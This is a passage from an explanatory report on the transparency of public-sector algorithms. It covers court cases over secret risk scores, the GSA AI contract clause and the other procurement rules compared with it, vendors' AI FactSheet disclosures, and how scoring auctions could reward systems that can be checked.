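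Smart Check then failed on real applications. In a 2023 pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, roughly the reverse of the earlier problem. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but didn't find more cases that warranted it. The city dropped the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

A readable model can therefore still predict poorly, and a correction that works on old data can fail on new applicants. The training data came from past investigations, which reflected what caseworkers had considered suspicious. The pilot applicants may also have differed from the people in that data, and choosing another model would not have fixed either problem.

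But Amsterdam learned this from a limited pilot, whereas Michigan made tens of thousands of false accusations before it found out. Amsterdam had set out in advance what Smart Check needed to achieve, and it would have earned nothing from renewing the system. A vendor with the same disappointing results would have risked its contract by publishing them. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who can also be biased and whose reasons are harder to inspect than a model with 15 inputs.

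## Can a vendor keep its model secret when a public decision is contested?

A vendor can usually keep its model secret from the public but may have to show it to a court. Judges have accepted a secret score that came with warnings, ruled against a school district that relied on one, and let a defendant's experts read a vendor's code in confidence. The broadest disclosure order came from Spain's Supreme Court and concerned software that the state ran itself, so no vendor's investment was at stake.

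### What trade-secret law protects

US and EU law both define a trade secret roughly as information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The owner doesn't have to register it or show it to an examiner, and the protection has no fixed end date. Patents, by contrast, expire, and an inventor has to publish the invention to get one.

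Trade secret protection lets a company sue people who steal its information or break a promise to keep it confidential. It doesn't stop a rival from working out the same formula independently, and it doesn't excuse the company from obeying a court. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) add in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure ordered by a government never counts as misappropriation, though the government may still owe compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a company could be owed compensation if the law had promised confidentiality when it handed over its data, but not if it had known that the government might disclose them. A public body that wants to publish a model is therefore less likely to owe compensation if it says so before anyone bids.

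Outsiders often can't tell whether a claim of secrecy is valid. Katyal (2019) explains in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that somebody has to examine the code to find out, and that most firms simply assert secrecy. In one breathalyser dispute, the supposedly proprietary code turned out to be mostly general algorithms.

Public-records requests have been a weak way to test these claims. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent requests to 42 agencies in 23 US states about prediction programs, including ones for bail, policing and child protection. Only Allegheny County supplied both its formula and substantial detail about how the developers had built it. Some agencies cited their vendors' secrecy, but many had few records to give. Sometimes the contractor had never handed them over, and sometimes nobody had written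 them, so there was nothing a court could order the agency to release.

People who contest a decision have stronger rights than people who are curious about it. In the US, constitutional due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. This procedure usually includes a chance to answer the evidence.

### A sentence and a secret score

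Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a COMPAS report that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

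Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its weights as a trade secret. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't check his scores without them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal. They reasoned that he could have corrected any wrong answers because he had seen the same report as the judge. It contained the scores and 21 questions and answers about his history, including 12 earlier arrests.

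That reasoning leaves out how the answers become a score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after the parole board turned him down. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, he couldn't show how much the mistake mattered because he didn't know how the answers were weighted.

The Wisconsin justices did limit how judges may use COMPAS. The score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community, and every report that includes one must carry four warnings:

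- The vendor's claim of secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs the factors.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

A judge who reads these warnings still doesn't know how far to discount the score. Wisconsin could have addressed the second warning without seeing the formula, by comparing old scores with later arrests, as New York had done. The case was also easier to decide because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

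Loomis learned nothing new about the formula. The vendor, by then called equivant, titled its account of the ruling *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*.

### Teachers' jobs and care budgets

Houston's school district licensed EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that used pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to their progress. The district treated low scores as grounds for ending a teacher's employment. SAS kept the calculations secret even from the district, which didn't check them. The district told teachers it couldn't correct a single score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores.

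In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could cost them their jobs. The judge rejected their other constitutional claims and saw no need to make the vendor, SAS, publish anything. If a policy of relying on secret scores was unfair, the remedy would be to overturn the policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact".

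The case settled later that year. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. SAS's formula stayed secret, but the district could no longer use the company's scores to dismiss teachers.

Secrecy failed more completely in Idaho. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for health and social care, sets yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many of those budgets fell sharply in 2011. The state wouldn't explain how it had calculated them and called its formula a trade secret, although it had built the formula itself and had no competitors.

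The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 and obtained the formula, a spreadsheet, through the court. According to the ACLU, officials had thrown out about two-thirds of the past records because of errors and gaps and based the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. A settlement the following year required the state to develop a replacement.

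The Houston judge could decide the process was unfair without knowing whether the scores were right. In Idaho, disclosure showed that the budgets were unreliable, which helped people who would have gained little from a better explanation of a bad formula.

### Reading the code in confidence

TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics, estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, whom they had charged with murder. Pickett's lawyers asked to examine the program's source code, which runs to roughly 170,000 lines. Cybergenetics argued that published validation studies were enough, and that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. It offered to let them inspect the code on strict terms, including a $1m liability if the code leaked.

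In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered that the defence's experts, but not the public, be allowed to see the code. Their access was under a protective order, which limits who can see confidential material and what they may do with it. The court wanted independent scrutiny before a judge decided whether the method was reliable enough to put before a jury.

Reading a system's code can reveal faults that validation studies miss. An expert who read the code of a DNA program built by New York City's crime laboratory found that it dropped data from some calculations without notifying users. However, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that source code often adds little to an explanation of machine learning. The code may describe only how a system learns, while the system's behaviour depends on parameters it derived from data. An expert would then need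 the trained model and a way to run test cases.

Idaho has removed the argument over secrecy for one type of tool. Since July 2019, the records and data that developers use to build or validate a pretrial risk tool, which helps courts decide whom to release before trial, must be open to public inspection and testing. Defendants can also see all the calculations and data behind their own scores, and vendors can't use trade secrets to block either kind of disclosure in a lawsuit. The law covers neither sentencing nor Medicaid budgets, so it wouldn't have helped Loomis in Idaho or the people in *K.W.*

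### A phone contract and an electricity discount

European courts have relied on data-protection and transparency law. A phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It claimed that trade secrets excused it from saying more, and an Austrian law generally supported such claims.

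In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. A complicated formula wouldn't meet this requirement, because the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A benefits office could write, for example, "If we had received your two missing documents, your score would have been 61 instead of 83, and we would not have rechecked your claim."

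A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law rules out a general exclusion like Austria's. They didn't disclose the formula and left the details to the court in Vienna. An expert appointed by that court had said CK needed the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check for consistency.

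CK's dispute was with a private company, but the same data-protection law applies to most public bodies. The right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means, but an agency can't always avoid it by arguing that its caseworkers make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself count as the decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

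In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. In 2018, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked how BOSCO worked. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the source code. In 2019, Civio reported errors that denied the discount to people entitled to it, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

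Two lower courts refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and security. Spain's Supreme Court weighed the competing interests and overturned those decisions in September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). Civio had said it would settle for the part of the code that makes the decision, but it reports that the ruling grants access to all of the code.

A court might order less disclosure from a private vendor. The Spanish state had no sales of BOSCO to protect, and the program checks conditions already set in public law, so anyone can compare its code with the regulation. No regulation specifies what a vendor's statistical score should be, so the code would show how the score works but not whether it is right.

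### Investment, gaming and security

Vendors and agencies defend secrecy on three main grounds. The first is that developers need it to recover their costs. This is a fair argument when a company develops a product at its own expense, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that it is much weaker for a custom-built system, because the agency has already paid for development.

They also argue that secrecy lasts too long for this kind of software. A rival can't buy a benefits office's scores and study them as it could a machine, because the scores are scattered across thousands of claimants. The vendor may also have learned from records that the office gave it at little cost, so its product is hard to copy even if it wasn't expensive to develop.

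*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* makes the good counterpoint that too much transparency could hurt small companies more than large ones. If rivals learn its method, a large company still has its sales staff and existing contracts, while a start-up may have nothing else to sell. That is a reason to prefer confidential inspection, as in *Pickett*, to publication.

The second defence is that people will game a system they understand. Cofone and Strandburg say this is a serious risk only under four conditions. The score has to be an imperfect measure of what the agency wants to know. People must be able to change something that affects it, at a cost that makes the change worthwhile, and the change must improve their score without making them any more deserving. The benefits office can apply these conditions to each row of its points table:

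| What the file shows | Can the claimant change it? | Would that be gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier overpayment | No | No |
| A change of income in the past three months | Yes, by reporting it late | Yes |
| Two or more missing documents | Yes, by sending them | No, unless they are forged |
| No review for over a year | No, the office schedules reviews | No |

Publishing the table would create one obvious weakness, which the office could reduce by checking incomes against tax records. Secrecy is easier to justify when people can avoid detection with little effort. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of police who identify gang members by watching their hideout. The method may be very accurate, but it stops working once the gang finds out and moves.

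The third defence is security. In the BOSCO case, a government official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and reach connected databases, which held tax records and showed who was disabled or had suffered gender-based violence. The danger is real, but it comes mostly from the code that handles log-ins and connections. The rule that decides who gets a discount doesn't help anyone break into a tax database, so an agency can publish it and let security specialists examine the rest in private. Keeping the code secret also doesn't fix its flaws, which an attacker could still find some other way.

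### Starting with the errors

Courts usually have to judge these defences before they know whether the system works well. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the system's mistakes instead. They treat whoever designs, buys or uses a decision system as an agent of the public, much as an estate agent acts for a seller. Agents can neglect their work or serve themselves when the people they act for can't see what they are doing. A public agency might tolerate wrongful refusals because wrongful payments embarrass it more, and secrecy then protects the agency as well as the vendor's method.

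The next step is to publish how often the system errs in each direction for each group of people, along with how its decisions are distributed. This reveals almost nothing that a rival could copy or a claimant could exploit. An overall error rate isn't enough because it can hide large differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg describe a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall, but 3% of the time for one group and 35% for another.

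If the results show that errors are rare for everyone, the vendor has its best case for commercial secrecy. If errors are common in both directions, the model has little worth copying, and Cofone and Strandburg would usually require extensive disclosure. Between those extremes, errors that fall mostly in one direction or a large gap between groups create a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the agency or vendor can rebut with a good reason for the pattern.

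Disclosure can then happen in stages, with a different audience at each stage. Everyone might see the error rates and training data sources. If those raise doubts, an independent auditor or a regulator could examine the model, and a court could let experts inspect the code under a protective order. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that these intermediaries can have conflicts of interest too, so it matters who pays the auditor.

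This is a better starting point than arguing over whether source code is property, but it depends on reliable error data, which a court can't collect if it jails everyone with a high score. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a missing error rate is a warning sign, that an agency can always report how its decisions are distributed across groups, and that a duty to publish would force agencies to collect better data. Their reply is convincing when a vendor never tested its product, but less so when nobody can observe the outcome. A vendor that calculates its own error rates can also still choose easy test data.

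Gaps between groups can also appear without any fault in the design. In this invented example, a flag means the same thing in both groups, because 60% of flagged people and 20% of the others go on to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Other people who reoffend | 100 | 160 |
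| People who don't reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of those, wrongly flagged | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

People in group A who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, because more of the group reoffends. The dispute over whether COMPAS is racially biased is partly about this problem. Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, the vendor would have to explain the gap. Different reoffending rates might be a sufficient explanation, or the difference might reflect biased arrest data. The test identifies systems that need a closer look, but someone still has to decide whether the vendor's explanation is good enough.

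It also does little for an individual claimant, who needs the reasons for one decision rather than an error rate. The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* meets that need, so the two approaches work better together.

### What a lawsuit changes for a vendor

Vendors have lost less in these cases than their customers have. SAS kept its formula while the Houston district paid the legal fees, and Cybergenetics had to show its code only to one defendant's experts. The stronger pressure on vendors comes through their customers. After Houston, a school district has good reason to ask whether it could defend a score that its own staff can't check. In the EU, customers risk complaints they can't answer if a vendor's product can't produce an understandable explanation.

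Courts apply this pressure slowly. The Houston teachers sued in 2014 and got their ruling in 2017. The Idaho case took four years to reach its main ruling, and Civio waited almost seven years for an order to release BOSCO's code. An agency will usually have renewed its contract, or built its work around the system, long before a judge considers the case.

Even a finished case may not help the next buyer. A protective order stops experts from telling another agency what they found in the code, and a settlement may leave the main question undecided. Lawsuits also tend to be about prison, jobs or essential care, where people have enough at stake to sue. If an office rechecks a claimant's file a month early, the claimant probably won't sue and may never learn that a score was involved.

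An agency can more easily get permission to inspect a model before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

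## What do procurement rules now require, and what do vendors disclose?

A procurement rule can help a buyer by making the vendor hand over information, by letting the buyer test the product, or by making it easier to leave the vendor. As of December 2026, most rules for buying AI still rely on disclosure, and vendors who fill in the forms often leave out how well their products work. But GSA, which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, has a contract clause that lets agencies run their own tests. The clause covers only products built on language models, so it wouldn't normally help an office buying the 200-field score.

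### How the GSA clause narrowed

GSA released the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The draft applied to purchases of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and used a broad legal definition of AI. Vendors objected, and GSA published a heavily revised version in June. GSA took comments on that version until 3 August, issued the final text at the end of September, and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October.

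| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Products the government is buying in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| When the government can suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
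| Removal costs the vendor owes after termination for cause | "Reasonable" costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to, so it may be missing from long agreements that began earlier, such as OpenAI's 27-month deal that began on 1 October.

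The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only inside its own business. When it applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A similar rule could have helped the city employees who had to sign a vendor's terms before they could try its product.

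The narrower scope addressed a reasonable complaint that the March draft covered too much. But a federal agency that buys a fraud score built with older machine learning gets none of the clause's rights. Nevada's pupil score and Michigan's fraud detector were state systems, so a federal clause wouldn't have governed them, but they show that products without a language model can also warrant testing.

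### Documents on request

The March draft let an agency ask a vendor to document things such as the system's decision-making logic, known biases and limitations, and performance metrics. However, the vendor had to supply only "existing commercial documentation". A vendor that had never measured its error rate would have had no figure to hand over, and this duty gave it no reason to start measuring.

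The June draft added that contractors didn't have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's account of what GSA changed after June doesn't mention this exception. Most agencies lose little when vendors withhold the weights, because their staff couldn't learn much from billions of numbers. The exception for trade secrets is more of a problem, since some vendors have told cities that even accuracy figures are their intellectual property. An agency can avoid that argument by measuring accuracy itself.

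Some of the documents concern political neutrality. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and both drafts spelled these out. The final version drops the list and asks vendors to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement-law scholar who had criticised the $1 deals, welcomed the change and said it reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Agencies can still ask for documents and test methods tied to the principles. A vendor can easily document how often its product gets a date wrong, but neutrality is much harder to document in a way that a sceptical buyer could check.

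For AI agents, the final clause requires a summary of what the system did. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), this covers the recorded steps, the choice of model for each task, the sources the system retrieved, and access by human reviewers. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it could still show a caseworker that an agent had opened the wrong claimant's file. The vendor has to summarize only the steps that the system performs and records, so it can reduce this duty by recording less. Zava recommends obtaining one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing.

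### When the vendor replaces the model

A vendor can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. Under the final clause, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model before retiring the old one. The overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one, as in the March draft.

Fifteen days is plenty for an office that already has 300 marked letters. It can run them through both models in an afternoon and spend the rest of the time on the letters where the answers differ. An office that still has to collect the letters and have caseworkers mark them may well run out of time. Zava says the evaluation window is "just a countdown" without the buyer's own tests.

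The contractor must also tell the agency about any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers less accurate. It must do so within seven days of identifying the change, which gives it a reason not to look closely. A vendor that moves an agency to a cheaper model without comparing the two may never identify a change to report, so the agency still needs to rerun its marked letters.

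Many contractors don't control the model they sell. If the developer retires it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November. A reseller that used all five business days would have left its customers 54 of the original 61 days. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down on 30 November too. A buyer that kept its tests there and used that version of Claude would have had to move its tests and evaluate a new model at the same time.

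### The right to run a test

The most valuable part of the clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. A vendor's published results may cover only the model, but an agency's chatbot also has instructions, filters and documents that affect its answers. Under the March draft, the vendor "must provide" the tools for such tests. Under the final version, the vendor need only make its best efforts to provide them, so an agency would be wise to try connecting its tests to the system before it signs.

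Under the March draft, the government could keep its test questions and methods secret. This is sensible because a vendor that has seen the questions can tune its product to them. But a vendor can't fix a fault, or challenge a bad test, if it doesn't know what went wrong. As a compromise for the most serious cases, the June draft required the agency to explain its finding in confidence and let the vendor try to fix the problem before ending a contract over the unbiased AI principles.

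The final clause allows tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that she didn't know exactly what "ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another advocacy group, thought the final text left less room for political misuse than the drafts had.

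This vagueness also weakens the incentive to build a better product. A vendor can invest in getting dates right if it knows agencies will check them, but it can't prepare for a standard that officials may define later. An agency could announce what it will measure and keep only the test cases secret.

The clause doesn't provide the cases, the staff to mark the answers or the money to pay them. By early December it had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, too short to show how often agencies will use the right.

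### Leaving with the data

The March draft had strong terms on portability, the buyer's ability to take its data to another supplier. It required vendors to use open formats and interfaces, avoid technology that would create dependence, and provide tools to export everything from conversation histories to custom knowledge bases. The export had to preserve the links between records so that another system could rebuild them. But the agency and the vendor could agree to revise these terms in an individual order, so a vendor in a strong position could have pressed the agency to weaken them.

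Even a perfect data export removes only part of the cost of switching. In the earlier example, converting data accounted for $8,000 of the $60,000, though open interfaces might also reduce spending on integrations.

The final clause requires the vendor, when the contract ends, to delete the government's data and anything developed specially for the government, and to document the deletion. This covers fine-tuned model weights, backups and indexes. Deletion protects confidential records, but it could destroy a model that the agency paid to tune. The agency can prevent this by giving different instructions in writing before the contract closes.

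The cap on removal costs limits what an agency can recover from a vendor that breaks the rules. On a $200,000 order, the agency could claim at most $50,000, and removal costs may not include the cost of installing another system. The right to suspend a system at any time is of little use to a department whose staff can't work without it. An agency needs a tested alternative before it can credibly threaten to suspend a system or remove it at the vendor's expense.

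### What vendors objected to

Vendors' most practical objection was that they couldn't supply information they didn't have. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors build on or use another company's model and can't force its developer to reveal intermediate steps or say whether it configured the model to comply with foreign laws. The Coalition wanted GSA to excuse contractors from any breach caused by a developer's refusal to cooperate.

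The complaint is fair, but the Coalition's proposed exemption would reward secrecy by contractors' suppliers. Suppose one contractor pays extra for a model whose developer answers questions, and a rival uses a cheaper model whose developer refuses. Under the exemption, both would meet the clause, and the rival could bid less. GSA's final text keeps the main contractor responsible but requires only best efforts in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. An agency could still treat a supplier's refusal to disclose as a reason to prefer another bid.

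The Coalition also feared for its members' intellectual property. The June draft gave the government ownership of whatever the model produced, even if the output drew on the contractor's own material. GSA's final definitions exclude that material and protect work that the contractor develops independently. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) raised a related worry that logs of an AI system's intermediate steps record the contractor's methods in detail. A competitor could easily copy a well-designed set of prompts, which is a good reason to give the agency a summary and keep the full log for confidential inspection.

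Other vendors wanted narrower obligations or none. PSC (2026), a contractors' group, welcomed several of the June changes but asked for clearer scope and a phased start. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data rather than on who developed the model, and the final clause largely follows that principle.

Unlike the documentation duties, one small change gives a product an advantage because outsiders can examine it. The clause restricts models under foreign control, but contractors don't have to pass those restrictions on to a "fully open" model. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes its architecture, parameters, code and datasets for anyone to inspect, so publishing the parameters alone isn't enough. Few commercial vendors are likely to give up their datasets for this exemption.

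### How the other rules compare

GSA's clause grew partly out of two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies. M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies to guard against lock-in through contract terms such as those on data portability and pricing. It also restricts vendors' use of government data to train their models, and Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* traces the March draft's limits on such use to this memorandum. M-26-04, from December 2025, implements the executive order on unbiased AI. It tells agencies buying language models to obtain basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model card, which briefly describes what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails. Both memoranda bind agencies rather than vendors, so a vendor has to comply only if the agency puts the terms in its contract.

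The European Union's AI Act treats many AI systems used in welfare, education and policing as high-risk and requires their suppliers to keep detailed technical documentation. This documentation is mainly for regulators, but the public body that buys a system also receives instructions for use, which must include the system's accuracy and known limitations. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems. A public body signing a three-year contract now could require the same documents in the contract instead of waiting.

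The Act also addresses the complaint from contractors that build on other companies' models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give technical information to businesses that build on those models, though the developers can still protect trade secrets.

The AI Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote. A benefits office that uses a points table written by people therefore avoids the paperwork that a machine-learning score would require, which gives buyers a modest reason to prefer simple systems. The same exclusion would probably cover a formula as harmful as Robodebt's. Exempting simple rules from documentation is reasonable only if something else requires the office to test them.

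A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses that go further than the Act. They provide for audits and the handover of datasets as well as documents. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, but no public body has to use either. IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard published in 2025 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the stages of a purchase, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract.

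Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is more useful to the public than to the buyer. Government policy, though not law, requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts with them directly. Departments must explain in the record what the tool does, why they use it and who supplied it.

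| Rule | Force | Information | Testing | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Mandatory in new GSA contracts for language-model products | Documents on request, notice of harmful changes | Agency runs its own tests | Suspension, deletion of data, capped removal costs |
| OMB M-25-22 | Binds federal agencies | Notice of new AI features | Monitoring during the contract | Portability and other terms against lock-in |
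| OMB M-26-04 | Binds federal agencies buying language models | Model card, use policy, guidance for users | Relies mainly on vendors' evaluations | Termination if the vendor doesn't fix a breach |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 under the agreed delay | Instructions for the buyer, a fuller file for regulators | Mostly by the supplier | No contract right for the buyer |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Documents and help with explanations | Audits | Handover of datasets |
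| UK recording standard | Policy for central government | Public record of each tool | None | None |
| IEEE 3119 | Voluntary | Questions for vendors | Steps for evaluating products | Guidance on contract terms |

US city and state governments gain little from most of the entries in this table, and many have turned to a voluntary form instead.

### What 39 completed forms contained

The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments formed in 2023, publishes the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The Coalition now includes more than 600 public organisations, and over 300 use the form. It also keeps a searchable collection of completed FactSheets, and a vendor must be listed in it before joining the Coalition.

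*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each form on a three-point scale from CDT, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed 19 people who wrote or used the forms, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. For training data, only seven forms got the top score, while ten got the middle score and 22 got the lowest. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Even vendors whose forms got the middle score rarely said which places or people the data came from, so a city couldn't tell whether the product suited its residents.

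Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. The vendors that reported results hadn't used any public test data, which makes their figures hard to compare. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A chatbot could score 90% by answering 900 simple questions about opening hours correctly and getting all 100 questions about benefits wrong.

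Many of the vendors treated the form as marketing. One told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and others filled the space with promises to "revolutionize government operations". In response to a question about performance, one reported a 70 to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report. A buyer would also need to know how many errors the faster reports contain. Some officials shared the vendors' priorities. One said they didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

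The interviews also revealed less cynical reasons for the gaps. Vendors expected competitors to use freedom-of-information requests to obtain anything they wrote down, and one called its methods "our edge". Others built their products on models such as GPT-4 and didn't know what data the developer had trained them on. These reasons explain the missing details about training data better than the missing test results. A vendor can test its own chatbot without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and a competitor would learn little from the error rate.

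These forms are not a fair sample of what vendors would tell a determined buyer. Vendors filled them in voluntarily, for publication, and often with no particular purchase in mind. A vendor competing for a large contract might say much more under a confidentiality agreement. But firms that join a coalition for responsible AI may be more open than those that stay away, and the study can't show which bias is larger. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true, and the Coalition's own review mainly checks that a form is complete.

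If the form were compulsory, vendors could no longer leave answers blank, but they could still comply with vague ones such as "high accuracy". Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that researchers study more specific requirements, such as New York City's rule for hiring software, which specifies how auditors must calculate differences between groups.

### Using a form to start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works poorly as a test of quality but well as the start of a discussion, and they don't conclude that governments should abandon it. For example, one vendor wrote that the conditions in which its product performs badly "totally depend on the use case". That answer is useless for comparing bids, but a city can respond by describing its own use and asking again. Another vendor said it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a city can ask who does the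 reviewing and what they look for.

Trust may also make vendors more candid. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". If a city rejects every vendor that admits a weakness, later vendors will claim to have none. One vendor said that sharing more had led to better opportunities in state and local government.

The argument has two weaknesses. A friendly relationship also helps a vendor with a poor product, because staff who like their contact may stop asking for evidence. Once a formal tender opens, a buyer usually has to treat bidders equally, which limits private conversations with any one of them. Conversations with vendors are therefore most useful before the tender, when staff can still turn what they learn into requirements for every bidder.

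Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the form with audits, pilots and tests, and advise the Coalition not to base a quality certificate on vendors' answers alone. Their interviews can't show whether conversations that began with a FactSheet led to better purchases. That would require comparing the products cities bought using FactSheets with those they bought without them.

### Britain's missing records

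A mandatory standard can also leave large gaps, as it did in Britain. The government announced in February 2024 that the recording standard would become compulsory for central departments. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress, reporting that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. Departments have published more since.

Nobody has published a full list of the tools that should have a record, so we can't tell from the number of records what share of those tools they cover. A department with three records might have three such tools or thirty. An auditor could estimate the share by taking a random sample of a department's software contracts, checking which products fall under the standard, and seeing how many of those have records.

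The duty to publish also falls on the department, which may not have the information. If its vendor refuses to say what data a model uses, officials can leave the entry vague or delay publishing the record while they negotiate. They would have more leverage if the contract had required the vendor to supply the information before the first payment.

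## How could a tender reward systems that can be checked?

A public buyer can make checkable systems more profitable to sell by changing how it scores bids. It can award points for the accuracy it measures instead of the accuracy a vendor claims, and count every year's cost instead of only the first year's. Vendors can still offer complex models under these rules, but they have to show that the complexity is worth its price.

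### Suppliers deliver what earns points

Economists call a tender with a published scoring rule a scoring auction. Suppliers decide what mix of price and quality to offer, and the highest score wins. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, modelled such auctions for government purchases. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, extended the theory to suppliers that differ in several ways at once, for example when one has low set-up costs and another can improve quality cheaply. In the simplest version:

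score = value of the quality offered − price

Suppose the formula values each hundredth of AUROC at $100,000. A vendor that can add a hundredth for $60,000 will do so, because it can then charge up to $100,000 more without lowering its score. It stops when the next hundredth would cost more than $100,000. Asker and Cantillon show that the score a vendor needs to win affects its price but not the quality it chooses.

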